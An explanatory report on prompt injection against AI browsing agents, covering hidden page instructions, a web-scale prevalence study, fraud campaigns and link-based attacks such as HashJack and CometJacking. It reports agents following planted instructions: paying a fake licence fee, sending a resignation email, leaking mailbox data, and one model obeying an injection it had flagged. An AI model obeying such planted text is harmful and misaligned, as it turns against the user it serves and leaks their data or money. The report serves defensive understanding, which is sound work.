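# How AI browsing agents handle hostile instructions in web pages, reflected input and false claims of authority

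## How can a web page give orders to an AI agent?

A browsing agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating. Several companies now offer agentic browsers, which have a browsing agent built in and often work inside the user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is one, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome does similar work as an extension to an existing browser. A browsing agent can't do its job without reading text that strangers wrote, and some strangers write text to steer the agent.

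In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, someone other than the user or the developer places text so that the model treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users, compares it to phishing, with the AI system as the scammer's target. On its help page for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

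### The agent's loop

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes a browsing agent as sensing, planning and acting in a loop until the task is complete. Its main case is Browser Use, an open-source agent whose code the researchers could inspect. Suppose a user asks such an agent to compare two kettles, A and B, on a shop's website. The loop runs roughly as follows.

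1. The user types the task: compare kettles A and B and say which is the better buy.
2. The browser fetches the product page.
3. Software around the model converts the page into a form that the model can take in. Most often it extracts the page's structure and text, though some agents work from a screenshot, and the choice affects which parts of the page reach the model.
4. The same software assembles a prompt. It holds the developer's rules, the user's task, a record of earlier steps, a list of available actions (open an address, type into a field, submit a form) and the text of the page, customer reviews included.
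5. The model reads all of this and writes out its next action in a fixed format, for example a command to open the specifications of kettle B.
6. The software parses that output and carries out the action in the browser. A new page loads, and the cycle starts again from step 3.

The user's logins matter at the sixth step. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data. If the user has an open session with a bank or a mail provider, the agent acts within that session. Some agents keep passwords away from the model. Browser Use, for example, can give the model a placeholder name and hold the real value on the user's side. But the software swaps the real value back in just before acting, so an agent that typed the placeholder into the wrong form would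 hand over the real password. Mudryi and colleagues built a working exploit against Browser Use, and their findings include credential theft.

In a hostile version of this example, someone uses the shop's ordinary review form, with no hacking, to post a line among the reviews of kettle B telling AI readers to recommend B whatever else the page contains. Step 3 extracts the line with the rest of the page, and step 4 puts it into the prompt a few hundred words below the user's request. In this basic loop, only the model, at step 5, can prevent the reviewer's instruction from overriding the user's request.

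### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of the templates developers use to build prompts, describes the boundary between instruction and data as purely textual. The model has to infer which parts of the sequence carry authority.

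Developers use role tags to label each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as the browser. They train models to rank these roles, so that an agent uses text from a tool as information but does not follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags govern how a model reads a passage. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations alone. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for tool output. For three of the models, the classifier gave ratings of between 79% and 88% for the user role, though it should have rated almost none of this text as the user's if the tags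 alone determined how the models read it.

Such a classifier captures only part of what goes on inside a model, but its readings correlated with what agents did next. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% when it found the most.

Still, agents do not obey every command they read. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. All but one of the models complied in 0% to 2% of runs; the exception, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, complied in 26%. The reason the others resisted is disputed. Ye and colleagues think the models had mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, not to track where text comes from. If that is right, resistance should weaken when an attacker uses unfamiliar wording, and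 they cite work by other researchers in which persistent human attackers succeeded against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

SQL injection is an older web security problem that is similar. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into the "name" field, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL there and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, as a value for the blank. The database then never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

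In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison hoped for the same solution: a model interface with one slot for instructions and other slots for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate slots, and that text in the data slot could still control the model. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

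David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and calls the comparison dangerous. He worries that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. He argues that there are no instructions or data inside a language model, only a prediction of the next token from the text so far. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The kettle case fits this description well, because the reviewer cannot open the user's mailbox but the agent may be able to. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage that a confused one can do.

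How permanent this is remains open to some disagreement. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists research towards a firmer separation, including blocks of context that the model may read but not execute, and policy engines outside the model that decide which content may authorise an action. The survey's view of present practice is much the same as David C's: delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful, but "they do not create a hard security boundary". OpenAI, which sells a product in this market, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

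### Who is attacking whom

Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI in May of that year as "command injection". Within days of Willison's post, people were tweeting instructions to a recruitment company's bot that replied to mentions of remote work, and making it post absurdities.

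Those were direct injections, which *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes from indirect ones. In a direct injection, the attacker acts as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless, and the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while it works, such as a web page or an email.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that someone else can attack an AI system without having access to it, by putting text where the system is likely to retrieve it. One of its cases involved Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page the user had open. Instructions on that page affected the model even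 when the user could not see them. The kettle review is an indirect injection of the same sort.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though Willison (2024) complained that the two terms are often confused. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. The typical jailbreaker is the user, who wants something the model was trained to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the request can look innocent. Recommending kettle B breaks no rule about dangerous content, and forwarding an email is a normal task for an assistant. Such actions are wrong because of who asked for them, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection.

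### Three routes to the agent

The review reaches the agent as page content, which is the broadest route. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic said that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script could carry hostile instructions.

The attacker can send the user a link instead of posting a review. Suppose the link opens the shop's search page, and the search term is the sentence telling AI readers to recommend B. Many sites print the search term above the results, so the agent reads the sentence on the shop's real page even though nobody posted it there. This is reflected input, which is text supplied through a link, search box or form that the page or browser returns for the agent to read. In August 2025 Anthropic described tests of browser-specific attacks, including injections through the text of a web address and the title of a tab.

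An authority claim is a statement in untrusted text that the text comes from, or is approved by, someone the agent should obey. Our reviewer might add that the shop's management requires the recommendation, or that the user has already agreed to it. Because the claim is only text, it can appear in a review or in a link. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a case that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email disguised as office correspondence stated that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

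### What counts as a successful attack

At worst, the kettle review costs the user some money, but the same mechanism can do far more harm in a mailbox. OpenAI published a demonstration in which its own automated attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed it and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

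Safety constraints exist because of cases like this. A safety constraint is a rule the agent should follow whatever text a page contains, such as asking the user before it buys something or sends an email, or never passing credentials to a third party. An agent can follow these rules and still fail at the user's task, as it does when it recommends kettle B on the reviewer's orders. Another agent might be completely fooled by the resignation email and still do no harm, because it has to ask before sending and the user says no.

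The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Some testers count attempts and others count scenarios, which can produce very different figures for the same agent. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defence inside the model, counts the runs in which the agent completed the injected task, and checks this automatically from the final state of the test environment. The paper also reports utility, the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent finishes, because an agent that stopped work at every odd sentence would have a low attack success rate but be useless.

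A single rate also hides differences in how the agent behaved. At least four outcomes are possible when it meets an injected instruction.

| Outcome | In the kettle case | Counts as a successful attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | The agent compares the kettles on their merits and does not mention the line | No |
| Reports it | The agent compares them and warns the user that a review contains orders for AI readers | No |
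| Starts to follow it | The agent drops the comparison and begins a case for B, but never delivers a recommendation | Only where testers count partial success |
| Completes the attacker's goal | The agent recommends B because the review told it to | Yes |

The usual score doesn't distinguish between ignoring a hostile instruction and reporting it, though only a report tells the user that someone is tampering with the page. An agent may also ignore an instruction without recognising it as hostile. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses a set-up in which the injected text appears only after the agent clicks a link, and notes that an agent may seem to resist because following the instruction is too much work. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, notes that some attacks fail because the agent happens to ignore them rather than because the defence stops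 them. It therefore reports how often the defence actively neutralised an attack separately from how often attacks succeeded.

An agent can start following an attacker's instructions without completing the attacker's task. In *WASP*, a benchmark of injections against web agents, Evtimov and colleagues (2025) found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but that the agents often struggled to complete what the attacker wanted. They called this "security by incompetence". *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses the same benchmark and reports both how often agents were diverted at any point and how often they completed the injected task. The first rate deserves more attention than it tends to get, because an agent that starts the attacker's task and fails has already stopped working for its user, and a more capable model might well succeed.

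## Which instructions in page content reach the agent and get followed?

The reviewer who posts a line about kettle B does not know what the agent will receive. Step 3 of the loop converts the page into a form the model can read and discards much of it, and an instruction lost in the conversion cannot mislead the model. Some agents get the HTML source, which contains the page's text and the tags that structure it. Others get plain text or Markdown, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers.

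Among these forms, a fuller version of the page can help a strong model do its task, but it also has more places to hide an instruction. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compares the accessibility tree, which is compact and centres on interactive elements such as buttons and links, with HTML, which keeps more of the document's structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at their tasks with HTML, while weaker open models often did worse. The two versions also differed in layout, so the extra information may not explain the whole gap. Still, developers of strong models have some reason to give the agent HTML.

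### Where an instruction can sit

The table shows what usually happens to an instruction in each position. Agents clean pages in different ways, so most entries have exceptions.

| Position of the instruction | Plain text stripped from the source | HTML source | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text, such as a review | Kept | Kept | Usually kept | Kept if on screen |
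| Text hidden by styling | Usually kept | Kept | Depends on the method | Dropped |
| HTML comments | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Metadata and structured data | Mostly dropped | Kept | Mostly dropped | Dropped |
| Image descriptions | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Text inside images | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| HTTP headers | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Visible text is the hardest to filter because it is what the agent visits the page to read. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used it to attack four agents, including Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator. The attacker could post comments or reviews or buy advertisements, but had no access to the agent's code. The researchers worded their instructions as tips that would help with the user's task, and reported success rates of 80% to 100% across attacks and models. They tested 2025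 systems working without supervision, so the figures may not hold for current products. But visible text reaches every type of agent they studied, whether the agent reads the page's code, a screenshot or both.

An attacker can use a web page's styling rules to hide a sentence by shrinking it to nothing, giving it the colour of the background or pushing it thousands of pixels off the screen. The sentence then doesn't appear in a screenshot, but a program that extracts text from the page's source still collects it. The accessibility tree includes some of this hidden text. Browsers leave out elements that are styled as not displayed, but they normally include off-screen text because developers also use it to give blind users extra labels. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) showed that text arriving through the accessibility tree can trigger an attacker's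 chosen action across many different user requests on the same site.

HTML comments are notes in the source that a browser never displays. Metadata includes the page's title and the summary that messaging apps show when someone shares a link. Structured data describes the page to search engines. For example, a shop might list the name, price and average rating of kettle B in a fixed format called JSON-LD. An agent that works from HTML may receive all of these, but most other agents receive little beyond the title.

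An image can contain words in the picture or in its alt text, the written description that screen readers speak aloud. Alt text is part of the HTML and the accessibility tree, and Markdown converters often keep it too. Words in the picture reach only agents that view the rendered page. *SnapGuard* (2026) deals with agents that work from screenshots alone, which can read a banner but not an HTML comment. *LoginTrap* (2026) lists pop-ups, banners and advertisements among the visual elements that researchers have already used to carry instructions. Shapira and colleagues note that combining screenshots with page code, as some agents do, gives an attacker more ways in.

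HTTP headers are lines of technical information, such as the file type, that a server sends before the page. They matter mainly for software that passes the server's raw response to a model, which a browsing agent has little reason to do.

A page can also change after it loads. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose scripts decoded hidden instructions after a delay. A scanner that checked only the original source would miss them, while an agent in a working browser might read them. The researchers counted 24 separate injection attempts on one page. An attacker who includes that many doesn't need to know which form of the page the agent will receive.

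### What a search of 1.2 billion pages found

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how often people put such instructions on real pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the phrases were variations on a few patterns, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also retrieved 3,346 matching records from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and so find servers that no page links to.

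A matching phrase is weak evidence by itself, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. The researchers grouped the 31,206 matches by wording and position, and two reviewers judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. They treated every match in a header as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This left 15,387 instructions, about half of all matches, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

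That is a small number for a search of this size. Only the Common Crawl part can indicate how common injections are, because Censys and Shodan returned only matches. In that part, 9,676 pages on 285 hosts contained a confirmed instruction, or about one page in 124,000. Most of the instructions were near-copies of one another. The researchers sorted the whole collection into 363 templates, and 54 accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common template, an order to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

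| Where the instruction sat | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, visible or hidden by styling | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Metadata | 221 | 1% |

So about half of the instructions were in headers, which an ordinary browsing agent would probably never see. The Censys and Shodan searches may have inflated this share, but they supplied only 3,312 of the confirmed instructions. Even if all of those were in headers, at least 4,575 of the 12,075 from Common Crawl were too.

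The researchers loaded the live pages in January 2026 to check what a visitor would see. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, they classed 236 as visible and 2,703 as hidden, and most of the rest were no longer on the pages. They counted text as hidden even if it only had less contrast than accessibility guidelines recommend or was outside the visible part of the window, so a person could presumably read some of it with effort or by scrolling. Low contrast was the most common method, with 2,397 cases, and many instructions combined several methods. Only 281 used the settings that stop a browser from displaying an element, which normally also keep it out of the accessibility tree. An agent that reads the tree would therefore still receive much of the hidden text.

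Site owners seem to have written most of the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78.4% to the site's own content, 20.1% to content that third parties had placed on a platform, such as job or marketplace listings, and 1.4% to user interactions. A planted kettle review would fall into one of the two smaller groups. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, although shopping and job sites had higher rates even among those.

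The instructions also tend to stay up. The researchers looked in the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Among pages with a copy from three months before, 93% already contained an injection. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve. These figures leave out any instruction removed before October 2025, because the sample includes only pages that still had an injection then. In the January check, which partly covers later removals, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared in three months, for example because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

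### Pranks, defences and attacks

Few of these instructions were attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose, and some had more than one. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the AI system, nearly always by making it produce nonsense. A group of 4,093 was meant to protect content, for instance by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. A group of 3,096 was meant to detect bots, typically by asking any AI reader to include a certain phrase in its reply. The kettle review would belong to a group of 1,521 that promoted something, such as a product, a source or (in 48 cases) a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or the developer's instructions, and 2,632 had no clear purpose beyond diverting the model.

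Researchers disagree about whether the largest group is hostile. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as an offensive use. Unit 42 gives demands for irrelevant output its lowest severity rating and describes the intent behind them as playful, protective or non-malicious. The text alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is hostile. One notice in the study's collection tells AI readers to return random numbers and then sets legal terms for training on the site, which looks more like a protest against scraping than an attack.

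*AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post from Google, reports similar findings. Google's researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, businesses promoting themselves over competitors, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. Instructions on one site were meant to lure agents to a page that streams endless text. The malicious examples included a small number of attempts to steal data and commands to delete the files on a user's machine, most of which looked like individual experiments or pranks.

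Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure covers only a few months, and it measures how often malicious instructions appeared in the archive, not how many succeeded.

Some instructions to AI readers are plainly benign. The Unit 42 article opens with a notice asking agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow the malicious links it lists. An agent can sensibly treat such a notice as information about the page, as it might a copyright notice. But a site has no authority over somebody else's agent, even if its purpose is defensive. If the user wants a summary and the page contains an instruction to produce random numbers, an agent that obeys has failed its user, although the site owner only wanted to keep scrapers away. An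 agent also cannot see motives, and a request to contact an outside address looks much the same whether it comes from a researcher trying to catch bots or from a thief.

### How page form affects compliance

The researchers then tested whether models follow the collected instructions. They drew 100 distinct injections at random, each with a page on which it appeared. They gave every page in four forms to 13 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and asked for a summary each time. One form was a snapshot, a structured outline of the page as the browser renders it. The researchers inspected all 5,200 runs by hand.

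| Form of the page | Followed the injected instruction | Gave no usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the clues that conversion to plain text removes. Suppose someone has hidden the instruction to recommend kettle B in an off-screen block. In HTML, the model can see the styling that pushes the block off the screen, which suggests that the sentence was not meant for shoppers. A comment or a metadata field gives similar clues. In plain text, the sentence appears between the price and the delivery terms with nothing to mark it as odd.

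The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. HTML and raw responses are long, and many runs failed because the page did not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. These runs count as non-compliance even though they don't show that the model resisted the instructions. Excluding them raises compliance on HTML only to about 1.4%, still well below plain text. But small models failed most often and were also the most likely to follow the instructions, so the real benefit of structure is probably smaller than it looks. The snapshot is a better comparison because few of those runs failed, and compliance was still under a third of the plain-text rate.

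The model may have obeyed more than 3.9% of the instructions it received. Plain text normally leaves out headers, comments and most metadata, and the random sample probably included injections in such places. The model could not have obeyed those injections because it never received them.

This protection would help less with an ordinary visible review. The markup might show the model that the line about kettle B is in the review section, but the line's styling wouldn't look suspicious.

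Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 8% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Across all four forms, the rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large open models, 0.6% for medium-sized models and 0.6% for closed-source models (five of 800 runs). Closed-source models mentioned the injection most often, in about a quarter of runs, while small models did so in about one in twenty. In six cases, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. For example, one warned the user about the page but still obeyed its instruction to switch to German.

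The models were only writing summaries and had no tools to misuse. The injections were also crudely worded, and 99% of the collection openly ordered the model to replace its task. Some of that uniformity must come from the search, which looked for phrases of this kind. If Ye and colleagues are right that models have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, these were the easiest instructions to resist. Shapira and colleagues got their high success rates with suggestions that seemed to help with the task, and the phrase search could easily miss a review written that way.

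A small test of consumer products shows that crude wording can still work. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* (June 2026) used a published review page for an invented brand of earbuds. An off-screen note on the page told AI readers to call the earbuds the best available and to add a unique tag to their answer. The author gave each of twelve assistants its own copy of the page and asked what a buyer should know. Server logs confirmed that nine of them fetched it. Mistral's assistant repeated the praise and the tag, while Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed out the attempted injection. Nearly all the assistants were run only once, so the results can't be used to rank them.

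The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery fails after about three months. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated this as fact, including three that had ignored the hidden note. A reviewer who wants to discredit a rival's kettle may therefore do better by inventing a defect than by inserting an instruction. Checking who is giving instructions, however carefully, would not catch the false claim.

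### Two live campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two sets of fraudulent websites and reports tests of 26 models against them. Zscaler sells security products, and the post ends with the name those products use for the threat, so the company has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously. However, the post names the models that failed and gives the conditions of each test.

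The first campaign targeted agents that help programmers. Its operators built a documentation website for a fake Python library and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help installing software might find it. In the page's structured data, they claimed that a missing licence key was causing an error and that a three-dollar developer licence would fix it, and they included a payment link. They repeated this in off-screen text. Elsewhere on the site, they requested a small cryptocurrency payment and then displayed a fake key. People who opened the page also saw payment options, so the operators were not relying on agents alone.

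Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and make payments, using a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a much higher share than complied in the summarisation test, although the two tests measure different things. One likely reason is that the payment looked like part of the task, since coding assistants often encounter licence errors and the page presented the purchase as the way to resolve one. Zscaler also suggests that agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, though it says this varies between agents.

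The test favoured the attacker. Zscaler told the agent to operate independently and gave it no spending limit. A product that asked before every purchase would have given the user a chance to refuse. Zscaler reports one outcome per model, not a rate over repeated runs, and does not show that any real agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the operator may have used the wallet in earlier attacks.

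The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. Hidden text instructed AI readers to ignore earlier directions, treat the site as the official one and rank it first for searches such as "DeBank login". The structured data named the real DeBank website as the publisher. An assistant that relied on these claims could send its user to the fake site.

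Here Zscaler asked the models which addresses they would trust, and varied what else they could see. When the genuine DeBank site was among the pages, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 marked the fake as legitimate when it saw it alongside other web sources but without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake. Both mistakes happened when the model had no genuine site for comparison, and a developer can supply one by having the agent look up the official address before it judges a page. That check isn't available for the first campaign, because the fake library had no genuine counterpart.

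### From prevalence to harm

A rate of one page in 124,000 may be reassuring for casual browsing. An instruction can do damage only if the agent opens the page, the conversion keeps the instruction, the model follows it, and the agent has enough access for the result to matter. Most of the instructions in the crawl would fail at one of these points or do little damage if they succeeded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one in its scam advertisement had fooled a working ad-review system. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several domains suggested organised tooling.

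Page counts can also understate the risk, because agents do not pick pages at random. The operators of both Zscaler campaigns worked to get their sites into search results for particular questions, so a handful of pages could reach a large share of the agents that ask those questions. A single review on a busy shopping site might also reach many agents. Khodayari and colleagues add that even a low success rate matters when an instruction stays up for months and the agent that reads it screens job applicants or answers customers.

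They acknowledge that their count is a minimum. It misses injections in images, most injections in other languages, and any wording outside their list of phrases. A site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the crawler. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now capable enough to be worth attacking and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

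Public crawls also leave out most pages behind a login, where a browsing agent can do the most damage. Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes, so neither search could have found an email like the one that made OpenAI's agent resign on its user's behalf.

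## What happens when text from a link or form comes back to the agent?

A crawler would also miss most instructions that exist only in links. When an attacker puts the sentence about kettle B in a link to the shop's search page, the shop doesn't store it. The sentence appears on the page only when somebody opens that link.

Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem, reflected cross-site scripting. The query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, carries data for the site, such as a search term. Many sites copy that data into the page they send back. If a site does this carelessly, an attacker can put a script in the link, and the visitor's browser will run it as if it belonged to the site. The standard remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that mark the start of code, such as angle brackets, with substitutes that the browser displays as text.

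*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents that look for security holes, gives the usual test for a reflected search term, which is whether the browser would execute it or only show it as text. Text that the browser only shows passes the test, but an agent can still be influenced by reading it. The sentence about kettle B contains no code, so escaping leaves it unchanged. Even a site with perfect protection against cross-site scripting can therefore pass a stranger's sentence to an agent.

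Text from a link can reach the agent in three ways. The agent's software may treat it as the user's prompt, or it may add the page's address, including that text, to the prompt as background. The site may also print the text on a page, where it looks like the site's own wording.

### The link as the user's prompt

Most major AI assistants let a link carry a question, according to Microsoft (2026), so a website can offer a button that opens the assistant with the question already typed. This is harmless enough if the user reads the question before pressing enter. But some assistants have copied the text from the link into the prompt box and submitted it automatically, treating it as the user's. If an attacker wrote the link, a model that ranks the user's requests above text from tools would give the attacker's text the higher rank.

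The security company Tenable documented this in ChatGPT in its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). One click was enough to run a prompt, which could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory or summarise a page containing further instructions. Part of OpenAI's eventual fix was to check whether the click came from the same site or elsewhere, using a line that browsers attach to a request, rather than to judge the prompt's wording.

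The damage can be greater when the assistant has access to a mailbox. In an attack it named CometJacking, the security company LayerX used a link to make the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, consult the user's stored data and connected accounts instead of searching the web. The agent then sent what it found to LayerX's server. Comet checked outgoing data but missed sensitive information once the agent had re-encoded it. LayerX collected emails and calendar invitations in its demonstrations.

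Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the same entry point in Microsoft's Copilot Personal. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first web request, and data theft continued even after the user closed the tab. The attacker's server supplied new instructions during the attack, so nobody could tell from the link alone what data would be stolen. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence that criminals had used the attack. Varonis later found the flaw again in the enterprise search of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a link on a real Microsoft domain could expose a user's emails and files. Microsoft rated this second flaw critical, although The Next Web notes that it scored only medium on a standard severity scale.

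OpenAI's Atlas browser had a different version of the problem, because one box takes both addresses and prompts. Jordà (2025) showed in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* that if a user pasted text that looked like a link but was not a valid address, Atlas could treat the whole string as the user's prompt and follow the instruction inside. Jordà works for NeuralTrust, a security company, and in his demonstration the agent only opened the company's website. He also says an agent could delete files from the user's Google Drive, but he did not test this. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) lists the finding in an incident database, with an AI-generated summary that reports no second test.

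Marketers regularly use this technique. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Each prompt combined a useful request, typically for a summary, with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The maker of kettle B could put such a button on its own website, and a shopper who clicked it in March might get biased advice in June. All the companies were real businesses, and some of the tools for making these buttons are free. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

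### The address as background

An assistant built into a browser may receive the address of the current page along with the page's text. The address can include a fragment, the part after a "#" sign. Browsers use fragments for things like jumping to a section of the page, and don't send them to the website. If somebody adds a sentence after the "#" in a link to the kettle page, the shop never receives the sentence and can't filter it. The page looks normal, but if the browser passes the full address to the model, the sentence enters the prompt.

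Simonovich (*HashJack*, 2025) tested this for the security company Cato Networks on Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome. On demonstration websites, he had the user ask an ordinary question, such as one about a bank's new services. All three assistants put false information from the fragment into their answers, including a fake support number, invented stock market news and a changed medicine dose.

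In Simonovich's tests, the model made much the same mistake in Copilot, Gemini and Comet, so the difference in harm came from what each product could do without asking. Copilot asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Gemini often turned links into Google searches, which made them less useful to an attacker. Only Comet sent data out by itself, passing the user's details to an outside server while answering a question about a loan.

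The attack failed on Claude in Chrome and on Atlas, and Simonovich doesn't explain why. The software may have removed the fragment before it reached the model. Or the model may have received the instruction but not followed it, in which case different wording might have worked.

The simplest remedy is to remove the fragment, which F5, another security company, recommends. The browser can keep the full address and give the model a shortened copy. But the query string can also contain a sentence, and it is harder to remove because an agent may need it, for instance to track which search results it is viewing. F5 also warns that logs, link previews and other software often copy whole addresses, so an agent that reads those could still receive the fragment.

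Link previews can also bring in text from the linked page. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation and add it to the prompt. The instruction is then in the page's metadata rather than in the link, but the user is no more likely to notice it.

### A trusted site that repeats the text

Scammers already use reflected input against people. Malwarebytes' *Scammers hijack websites of Bank of America, Netflix, Microsoft, and more* (2025) describes Google ads that appeared to lead to a company's support page. According to TechRadar's *Tech support scammers are forcing their fake phone numbers into real webpages*, the links opened the companies' real websites but contained a fake support number, which the sites then displayed. Candid.Technology quotes Malwarebytes as finding that Netflix's search function "blindly reflects" whatever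 is in the query. The scam needs no script, because the victim sees the genuine address in the browser, trusts the number and calls it.

An agent looking up a support number for its user could make the same mistake, and an attacker could also include an instruction for the agent. But nobody seems to have published a test in which a browsing agent follows an instruction that a website repeated from a search term, form entry or error message. The closest evidence comes from AI tools that read other kinds of returned text.

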